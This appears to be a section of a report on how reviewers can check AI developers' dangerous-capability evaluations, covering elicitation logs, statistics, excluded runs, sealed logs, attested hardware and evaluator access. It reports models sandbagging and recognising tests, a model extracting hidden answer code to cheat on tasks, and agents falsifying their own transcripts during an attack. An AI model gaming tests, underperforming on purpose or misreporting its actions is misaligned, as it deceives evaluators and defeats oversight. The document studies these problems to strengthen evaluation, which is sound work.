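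Larger token budgets don't raise scores on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, as in code. METR's preliminary result for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed when it allowed 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. A developer can run this sort of check and report how scores change with the budget.

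### What an elicitation log should contain

Elicitation is partly craft, so a summary such as "we used state-of-the-art elicitation" can't be checked. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of the tuning and report the changes that failed as well as those that worked. The institute records the failures so that colleagues don't repeat them, but they are just as useful to a reviewer, because a list of successes alone can't show that the testers had run out of ideas.

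A log that a reviewer could use would have these entries:

| Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, tool and scaffold version, in order | Whether the testers tried different kinds of change or reworded one prompt |
| Score after each change, with the number of runs | Whether the gains had stopped, and whether they exceed chance |
| Tasks used for tuning and tasks held out | Whether improvements carry over to new tasks |
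| Tokens, turns, time and money per run, and how many runs hit a limit | Whether a larger budget might have raised the score |
| Staff hours and skills | How the effort compares with an attacker's |
| Fine-tuning and removal of safeguards, with any refusals that remained | Whether the score reflects ability or willingness |
| Stopping rule, with the date of writing | Whether the testers stopped for lack of progress or because the score was nearing the threshold |

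None of this needs to be long. Scores, hours and budgets are rarely too sensitive to publish, though the prompts and scaffolds for a test of dangerous abilities may be.

### Reading two logs against the threshold

Suppose the invented developer improves its scaffold on separate practice tasks. After each change, it runs the 40 test tasks but doesn't use the results to choose the next change. Here are two logs it might produce, where the 15% comes from the original scaffold.

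| Log | Start | After change 1 | After change 2 | After change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 15% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Rising | 15% | 19% | 24% | Stopped |

Both final scores are below the 25% threshold. In the rising log, the score gained four points and then five, and a further gain of just over one point would take the model over the threshold. The developer could truthfully write "24%, below our threshold", but nothing in the log suggests that 24% is the model's limit.

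The flat scores in the log suggest a plateau, and the claim still holds, though with a margin of four points instead of the ten implied by the original 15%. But with 400 runs at 21%, chance gives a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the true rate could be about 24%. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of nearly 3 points, so the last change could have produced a real gain of four points that the scores didn't reflect. More runs would show whether it did.

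A plateau also shows only that the kinds of change the testers tried have stopped helping much. Astra's scores in the Standard harness rose by 16 points when ARC Prize raised the reasoning effort from medium to high, then by 4.5 and 3.4 at the next two settings. A tester who changed only the reasoning effort would have seen the gains shrink and guessed that scores would level off somewhere in the sixties. Changing how the harness handled memory then added 36 points. A reviewer should be wary of a plateau if the log records only prompt edits.

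### Tuning tasks and held-out tasks

Testers who improve a scaffold by studying failures on particular tasks will overfit it to those tasks. They may add a hint about one program's odd file format, or a time limit that happens to suit ten exercises. The score on those tasks goes up, but little of the gain carries over to other tasks. Nadgir and colleagues point out that developers also overfit to whole benchmarks, because they adjust prompts, time-outs and recovery tricks against the same public tasks for months.

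The usual remedy for overfitting a scaffold is to tune it on one set of tasks and measure on another. METR (2024) calls these the dev set and the test set in an example protocol for eliciting models' abilities. It treats a much higher score on the dev set as a warning, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. It suggests then trying a less closely fitted scaffold, in case overfitting is lowering the test score.

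In a safety test, overfitting can create a false plateau. Suppose the logged test score levelled off at 21% while the score on the practice tasks rose from 15% to 45%. The testers were still making progress, but only on peculiarities of the practice tasks, so the two scores of 21% show only that this line of work had stopped improving performance on other tasks. The plateau would be more convincing if the practice score had also levelled off at about 21%.

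Held-out tasks should also resemble the real threat. Nadgir and colleagues tested agents on reproduction tasks from other fields, mainly engineering and physics, and the top scores stayed high. With only 19 tasks, though, GPT-5.4's score of 89.5% at medium reasoning has a confidence interval from 69% to 97%.

### When to stop

A developer that hopes for a low score has every reason to stop early. That's why the rule for stopping needs to be in writing before the work begins. METR's protocol offers one. It sorts failures into three kinds:

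- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. The agent code cuts off the instructions, say, or the model refuses.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a technical concept.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one set of tasks that may do harm on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Testers must work on the dev set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed either all the major causes of failure or the five biggest. New causes appear as they fix the old ones. Then they run the test set. If spurious failures occur there, the testers must repair and rerun those runs, patch them and continue, or count them as successes.

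Counting refusals and crashes as successes can decide whether a claim holds. The flat log ends with 84 successes in 400 runs, or 21%. If 16 of the 316 failed runs ended in a refusal or a crash, and the testers counted them as successes, the total would be 100, or 25%. AISI found that one model refused in 10% of its transcripts, so 16 in 316, about 5%, is plausible.

Reviewers can check compliance from the transcripts, since the protocol requires a short account of why each failed run failed. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance. METR suggests having another team try later, which is a good idea because it could show that the declaration was wrong.

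When METR published the protocol in March 2024, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall neatly into the three kinds, and it called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but warns that correcting failures in the test runs may take a lot of labor.

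UK AISI is working on a stopping rule called "minimum informative budgets", in which testers would keep raising the token limit until doing so no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. Irregular suggests watching the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the limit rises, this cost starts high, falls as longer runs begin to succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The low point is a sensible place to stop to save money, but a rich attacker would go past it, and so should anyone who wants to claim that a model can't do something.

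### Models that hold back

A flat log might also come from a model that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists three kinds of evidence against sandbagging: the model cannot think of it when asked about such strategies, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and its results look normal, with better scores on easy tasks than on hard ones.

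According to the argument from the profile, a model that holds back on a few tasks will show a noticeable dip, while one that holds back on many will run into engineers who are training it to do better at that kind of work. But people can notice a dip only where they know what performance to expect. The essay gives the example of a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector, for which nobody has a reliable forecast.

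An odd profile is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was far out of line with its other results because of the harness.

The essay concluded that the models of its day were incapable of targeted sandbagging, but that is less reassuring now. Although the agents that falsified their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack weren't underperforming, they were acting on beliefs about how someone would score them.

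Fine-tuning is the most trusted way to bring out an ability that a model doesn't show. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on models that researchers had built to hide abilities, some of which answered properly only when the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked. METR's protocol suggests testing the evaluators' own procedure on a password-locked model, and a log could include the result. If the procedure recovers most of the hidden ability there, its failure to find more in the real model is some evidence that little more is hidden. However, researchers chose how these test models hide abilities, and a model hiding them for its own reasons might do it differently.

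Fine-tuning can fail in several ways, according to the essay. A model might hold back only on the test tasks that matter most, if the training set contains nothing like them. If the training data consists of human demonstrations, the model may learn to imitate a person who is worse at the task than it is. It may also distinguish its own text from text a person wrote, and cooperate only on the person's text. The training may also teach the model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. This last problem hardly matters for a claim about human misuse, because an attacker with the weights could do the same training.

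A model can also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Its reasoning text can reveal this if the model writes that it suspects a test. Evaluators can compare test scores with results on similar work in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to hold back. Models don't recognize tests consistently. METR interpreted GPT-5's remarks to an imaginary user as a sign that the model hadn't recognized it was in an automated evaluation.

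Logs can't distinguish a model that can solve 21% of the tasks from one that could solve 60% but deliberately fails the same runs whatever the testers try. Both would score 15%, 19%, 21% and 21%. Fine-tuning, control models and reasoning text make the second possibility less likely, and a developer should report how much of each it used. If a model can plan around its tests, though, a claim of inability also depends on the assumption that the model was honest, which the evaluation didn't measure.

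### How much effort is enough

A claim about misuse only has to cover the likely attackers, as Barnett and Thiergart grant, and testers can compare their own effort with the effort those attackers would make. Critics object that testers could always try another prompt or use a bigger budget, so no log could show that they did enough. That objection is correct when the claim is that nobody could ever get the model to do something.

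*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for, and are probably more skilled individually. Because the comparison depends on labor and skill, the log should include staff hours. UK AISI also considers access to computing power and knowledge of the subject, which attackers need to write good prompts and judge the answers. The EU's code of practice likewise asks developers to match their elicitation to that of potential misuse actors.

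Suppose the stated attacker for the invented test is one competent programmer with two months and $10,000. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that buys 1,000 runs with a cap of 50 million tokens, or 25 attempts at each of 40 targets. A developer who made ten attempts per task at 2.5 million tokens has tested less than this attacker could do, whatever its log looks like, and could close the gap just by spending more money. Developers seldom spell out this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this point because the framework listed elicitation techniques without linking them to what attackers might do.

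Matching the effort put into a test to an attacker's effort has limits. Scaffolds improve and tokens get cheaper, so the claim needs a date, and the developer has to repeat the test as methods advance. If the weights are public, the attacker can use everything the open research community later invents, and the essay acknowledges that a developer probably can't match that. The comparison also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own.

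## Scores per task, excluded runs and completeness of the record

Even if the invented developer has elicited its model well and graded the runs fairly, it still has to turn 400 marks into one percentage. A reader who sees only that percentage can't tell which tasks the successes came from, whether the developer left out any runs, or how many times it ran the whole test.

### What one average can mean

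A 15% success rate on 40 tasks can reflect different patterns of ability. A model with a 15% chance of solving each task on every attempt would fail a given task ten times in a row with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it would solve about 32 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts. A model that always solves six tasks and never solves the other 34 would still solve only six in ten attempts. On UK AISI's best-of-ten measure, the first model would score about 80% and the second 15%.

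The two models also pose different risks. The first is unreliable on every task. That hardly matters to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it matters a lot to one who gets locked out after a failure. The second may have learned to exploit one kind of weakness reliably. If all six tasks involve badly configured databases, for example, a reviewer with the score table knows which real networks to worry about.

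Real models fall somewhere in between. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

### How wide the interval should be

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p from N runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

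With p = 0.15 and N = 400, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 11.5% to 18.5%, well below the 25% threshold. But the formula assumes that the runs are independent. In the second pattern, the ten runs of each task all end the same way, so nine of them add no information.

The alternative is to treat each task's success rate as one observation. With m tasks, and s as the standard deviation of their success rates, the interval is

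p ± 1.96 × s / √m.

In the second pattern, six tasks have a rate of 1 and 34 have a rate of 0, so s is about 0.36. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4% to 26% and includes the threshold. This formula is crude for so few successes, and Wilson's formula, which works better with small counts, gives about 7% to 29%.

The right interval depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that the model solves 15% of these 40 tasks, the second pattern leaves almost no uncertainty, because a rerun would give the same six successes. If the developer claims something about attacks on networks in general, the 40 tasks are a sample of a wider set, and the wide interval applies. Safety claims are nearly always of this broader kind. Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the testers drew the tasks at random,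 when in practice they write the tasks they know how to build.

For patterns in between, statisticians multiply the variance from the first formula by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. The correlation is 0 if every task is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always or never solves each task. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks that it sometimes solved, ρ would be about 0.67, and METR's six runs of each task would give only about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Extra runs of the same tasks therefore soon add little precision. Running 400 different tasks once each would bring the interval back to 11.5–18.5% in either pattern, but would require writing 360 more hacking tasks.

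Tasks can also resemble one another. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how it accounts for this with a hierarchical bootstrap. The bootstrap draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times produces a spread of results, which gives the interval. The method requires the score of every run and a list of which tasks belong to each family.

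### What item-level data reveal about the tasks

Scores for each task also help reviewers judge the tasks themselves, if the scores cover many models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* comes with an archive called OpenEval, which has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. The researchers used it to calculate two statistics that exam boards use for their questions. Difficulty is the average share of the available marks that models earned on an item. Discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on an item and their total scores on all the others. Stronger models do better on a sound item, so the correlation is positive. If it is zero or negative, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous.

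The researchers analyzed 567 items from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which harnesses disagreed, using 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, but others had values close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on these. The researchers also analyzed 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak items, as its designers intended, but some remained despite expert review, and many items were already too easy to separate current models. The estimates barely changed when the researchers resampled from a larger pool of 122 models.

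Task 15 of bAbI is an old test of deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. To check whether the test measures deduction, the researchers grouped items on which the same models tended to succeed. The three resulting groups matched the answer words. One contained only items with the answer "sheep", another almost only items with the answer "wolf", and the third mostly items with the answer "mouse" or "cat". So the scores partly measured which animal a model tends to name, which an average accuracy on bAbI would not have shown.

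A developer can't calculate discrimination from one model's results, but it could run the same danger test on its older models. If the weakest model solves a task and the strongest doesn't, the task may be broken, or the newer model may be refusing it. These statistics are limited even with a large pool, because models share training data and ancestry, so 72 models provide less information than 72 independent test-takers would.

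The usual objections to releasing such data are the burden on evaluators and the risk that future models will train on the test. The OpenEval researchers reply that evaluators already have the responses, so they needn't rerun anything, and that they can hold some items back or release them after an embargo. A simpler compromise for dangerous topics is to replace task names with numbers. The invented developer could publish its 40 rows of 10 marks this way, which would let anyone recalculate every interval above without revealing how to hack.

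### Runs left out or counted differently

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the treatment of a few runs. Its headline figure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

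METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
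| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The gap is so large because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Without failures on long tasks to lower the curve, the program has to extrapolate to find where it crosses 50%. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

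METR still concluded that the model didn't reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer with all of METR's runs could therefore recompute all three horizons but couldn't check the conclusion.

Discarding doubtful runs often biases the score. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding those runs removes failures and raises the score. Counting them as failures makes the score too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks would show whether the model can solve them honestly, but this requires more work and continued access to the model.

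For a simple success rate, a reviewer can work out how many disputed runs would change the verdict. In the invented test, the model reaches 25% if the developer wrongly marked 40 successes as failures, since (60 + 40) / 400 = 25%. If the dispute is only over which failures to exclude, the developer would have to exclude 160 to reach 25%, since 60 / 240 = 25%. Five exclusions can't matter much under either count, but the reasons for 50 deserve a close look.

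The record needs to list every run that started, including those that crashed. METR launches about 1,000 runs to measure one model and often has to restart some when its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Before METR finalizes new scores, several people check the runs that software or staff have flagged for cheating. A reviewer would want the reason for each exclusion, its date, and whether whoever excluded the run already knew how it had ended.

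Analysts can also change a result without touching any run. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep curves, which METR now calls a mistake. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models. Removing it cut recent models' values by up to 20%. In the same note, METR tried other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6:

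- Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cut its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks caused most of the drop, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public ones.
- Marking every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut the horizon from 12 hours to 9. Better results gave a worse score, because without failures on easy tasks the program could fit a steeper curve.
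- Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks might cut recent horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to 60%.

METR found that reasonable analysis choices generally gave results within its wide published intervals, and it considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Outsiders can test that view because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, used the data to point out that only 14 samples covered tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered for models in 2025.

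### Reporting the best of several tests

Suppose the invented developer runs the whole 400-run test five times and reports the lowest score. Every transcript it hands over is genuine and its arithmetic is correct. If the true rate is 15% on every task, the lowest of the five scores will average about 13%. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, and the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

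A standard deviation of two points between tests matters when a model's true rate is near a threshold. A model with a true rate of 26% would score below a 25% threshold in about three tests out of ten, and the chance that at least one of five tests falls below it is about 84%.

Choosing which set of tasks to report distorts the result more than choosing among repeated runs of the same set. If the model always solves the same 15% of possible tasks and never solves the rest, every run on one set of 40 gives the same score. Five random sets of 40 would give different scores, and the lowest would average about 9%.

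Published results can be selective without any intent to mislead. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and it warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record. It also names recent models for which it has no figure, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Developers who report on their own models rarely list the tests they ran but left out of their reports.

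### Registering the plan and sealing the logs

Registration is the oldest defense against choosing results afterwards. For the invented test it would go like this:

1. Before the first run, the developer writes down the checkpoint's hash, the tasks, the number of runs per task, the settings, the grader, the rule for excluding runs, the formula for the score and the threshold.
2. It deposits this plan with an organization it doesn't control, which records the date.
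3. It gives each run a serial number when the run starts, so that a crashed or abandoned run leaves a trace.
4. It reports every numbered run and lists each departure from the plan.

Registration proves that the developer had fixed its rules by a certain date, but the developer could already have run the test several times and registered the version it liked. To rule this out, someone outside the company has to supply something the developer couldn't have had earlier, such as the tasks themselves.

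Hashes can stop the developer from changing the logs later without being detected. The developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing each of the 400 logs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single string remains after nine rounds. This takes seconds on a laptop. The developer publishes the final string on the day of the test, which reveals nothing about the transcripts. If a reviewer later asks for log 217, the developer hands over that log and the nine neighboring hashes needed to recompute the final string, and the reviewer compares the result with the published one. Developers should add a random number to each log before hashing it, because otherwise anybody could guess a short record such as "task 12: fail" and check the guess.

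Sealing the logs this way makes spot checks much stronger, because the developer can't replace or edit the transcripts a reviewer picks at random after the hash is published. But a hash can't show that the logs were accurate when they were sealed. The agents that falsified tool calls in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack did so before anyone could have sealed the logs. A developer could also keep a second set of logs that it never hashed.

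Evaluators can record a grader's scores before the grader learns which model it graded. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes doing this on a blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to alter. In the pilot study, judging models changed some of their scores after learning which models they had graded.

### Attested hardware

Sealed logs don't show which model produced them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer has a commercial reason to swap versions, since the model that does best in a safety audit may not be the one that sells best. The evaluator wants to hide its test questions so that they don't end up in training data, and neither side can simply hand its files to the other.

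Some processors have a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of the machine whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When software starts inside it, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature, a process called attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside an enclave. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor its encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions. The signed statement goes into a public log. Users of the model can later ask for a signed statement that the model answering them is the one that got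 that score.

The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors, with the weights compressed to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of running it in the enclave at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors without an enclave and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their own prices put the second figure at about 48. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. A similar drop in a test for dangerous abilities would understate what the uncompressed model can do.

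Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared speeds with the protection on and off on one machine with up to eight graphics processors. Well-configured software lost about 1–3% of its speed, and standard configurations lost 30–40%. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four processors. The researchers work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not test whether the protection holds or measure the overhead of attestation itself. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already sells a service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

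With attestation, readers have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers may still extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on chips from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust, but then breaking the security of one chip is enough to leak the model or the questions.

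Two gaps matter more for a reviewer. First, the prototype certifies and releases only an aggregate result, without the individual scores behind it, though the enclave could easily output hashes of the individual transcripts as well. Second, Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication, which seems to leave room for an operator to cut the connection before an unwelcome score reaches the log. When the evaluation involves agents, the tools and target machines must also run inside protected hardware, because otherwise the developer could feed a genuine model false tool results.

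### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it or requiring the auditor to trust the chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers. It commits to the weights and the intermediate values with short fingerprints, so it can't change them afterwards. The auditor then sends random challenges. Checking a sum of about a billion terms, for instance, takes only 30 rounds of challenge and reply, and a developer with a false total would almost certainly fail one.

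*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to claims about a finished model, and the order of its steps matters for selective reporting. The auditor first chooses what to measure and which values are acceptable, and the developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't tune the checkpoint to them. Finally, the developer calculates the score and proves that the committed weights produce it on those texts.

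Generating a proof for one 512-token text took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took under half a second. Fingerprinting the weights of the smaller models took another two to three and a half minutes, once per model. These figures are optimistic because Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the times. The proof covers a rounded copy of the weights. The score comes directly from the model's probabilities for fixed text, so a hacking test would also need proofs for the generated text, the tools and the grader.

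Scale is the larger obstacle. If each of the 400 invented runs used AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, the test would involve a billion tokens. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves up to 174 tokens a minute on a single machine, for a model with only 124 million parameters. At that speed, the proof would take about 11 years. They also list a vendor's blog post that claims 53 tokens a second on one graphics processor, for a model with 31 billion parameters. That would cut the time to about seven months on one chip, or a few days on a hundred, but nobody has peer-reviewed the claim.

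Cheaper methods give weaker guarantees. Several parties can repeat the calculation and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one is honest, or an auditor can compare statistical fingerprints of the model's internal activity. The strongest evidence still has gaps that depend on how the parties use it:

| What the developer might have done | Registered plan | Hashed logs | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
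|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten a transcript after the test | Doesn't catch it | Catches it | Catches it if the enclave hashed the transcripts | Catches it if the proof covers the transcript |
| Tested a different model from the one it released | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it | Catches it if users can check the released model's hash | Catches it if users can check the released model's fingerprint |
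| Changed the exclusion rule after seeing the scores | Catches it | Doesn't catch it | Catches it if the plan fixed the code | Catches it if the plan fixed the equations |
| Run the test five times and reported the lowest score | Catches it if an outsider sees every run | Catches it if an outsider sees every run | Catches it if every result reaches the public log | Catches it if the auditor sets the texts and random seeds |
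| Included 16 impossible tasks | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it |

None of these techniques shows that the tasks were well chosen. A valid proof could certify the invented 15% even if 16 of the 40 tasks were impossible and the true rate was 25%. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety. Preventing hidden repeat testing is easier and doesn't require cryptography. If an outside evaluator holds the tasks, hands them over once and records every run itself, the developer has no earlier attempts to hide.

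## Access to the model and to sensitive material

A reviewer who doubts the invented developer's 15% could ask for the model, to rerun the test or repeat the elicitation with more effort, and for the developer's records, to recompute the score or regrade the 400 runs. Developers have different reasons for refusing each request, and neither kind of access replaces the other.

### Levels of access to the model

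Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three depths. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and the chance to fine-tune it on chosen data. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's internal activity as it runs. Within these depths, reviewers can ask for several different things:

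| What the reviewer gets | Depth | Rechecks it allows | What it leaves out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released product only | None before release | A rerun under a customer's conditions | Ability hidden by refusals and filters; rate limits may allow too few runs |
| Queries to the tested checkpoint | Black-box | A rerun; re-eliciting with new prompts and scaffolds | Whether a failure was a refusal or an inability, if safeguards are on |
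| Reasoning text | Black-box | A search for refusals and deliberate failure | Anything the model does without writing it down |
| A version without safeguards | Black-box | A rerun of tests that the developer ran without safeguards | Ability that prompting doesn't bring out |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | A more precise rerun of short-answer tests | Little gain on long agent runs |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Re-eliciting through training | Ability that a model withholds even after training |
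| All activations and gradients | White-box | A search inside the model for hidden abilities | Nothing in the model, though the methods are immature |

Access to output probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries needed to evaluate short answers. Suppose a model picks the correct letter on a multiple-choice question with probability 0.15. An evaluator who can only sample answers gets an estimate with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 / n) after n answers, so it takes 1,275 answers to bring that down to one percentage point. An evaluator who can see the probabilities reads off 0.15 after one query. Reading off the probability doesn't work for hacking tasks, because an agent's success depends on thousands of tokens and on what its tools return.

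Developers have a reason to hide a model's scores for all possible next tokens. The model computes each set of scores from one internal list of numbers, and anyone who collects enough complete sets can use linear algebra to find the length of that list, which is one measure of the model's size.

A developer can give outside evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights, by keeping the model on its own servers and letting them work through an interface or on site. Even so, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

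No row in the table lets a reviewer recompute or regrade the developer's original result, because both checks need records. Charnock and colleagues grade access to information separately, then combine all the grades into three overall levels. At the first level, evaluators get black-box access and the developer's assertions about its own test runs, which may be as brief as a yes or no. At the second, they get grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's methods. They get white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts only at the third.

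An evaluator at the second level could therefore fine-tune the invented developer's model but couldn't read any of its 400 transcripts. The paper puts transcripts last because they might reveal details of pathogens, scaffolds or weak points in safeguards. That concern hardly applies to a score table with numbered tasks, which a developer could share at the first level.

### What outside testers get, and on what terms

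Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so testers may examine a different version from the one it releases.

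OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about contract terms. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Some have received reasoning text, selected internal results, models without safeguards, and a promise that OpenAI won't keep their queries. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, whatever their results, and some decline.

The published contract excerpts require testers to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval, and they define confidential information to include the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released to the public. A pre-release checkpoint may never be released in that exact form, and a version without safeguards almost certainly won't be. So a tester might publish its conclusion, with OpenAI's approval, while the transcripts that others would need to recheck it stay secret. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality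 after two years, except for trade secrets.

Outsiders can also review records instead of running tests, which suits a claim whose original test costs too much to rerun. OpenAI took this approach with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them, which few outside groups could afford to repeat. Over several weeks, it gave assessors its evaluation runs and details of the training. It changed its method in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

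### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has tried to set minimum conditions for this work in a standard called AEF-1. The standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant.

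SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks developers for a model snapshot close to the version customers will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. In its reports, it lists the configurations it tested and how long it had them, and discloses when access was too limited for a sound judgment. It takes no funding that depends on results. Developers see a draft and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavorable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

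That last rule lets a reader judge a report with gaps. The standard is weaker on access because it doesn't define "sufficient" and evaluators have little power to insist on access. Bucknall and colleagues point out that external testing mostly rests on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation.

Practice can also fall short of the principles. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish, which gives the company more power than marking confidential passages in a draft would. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

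### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (covertly work against their developers), makes the case for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

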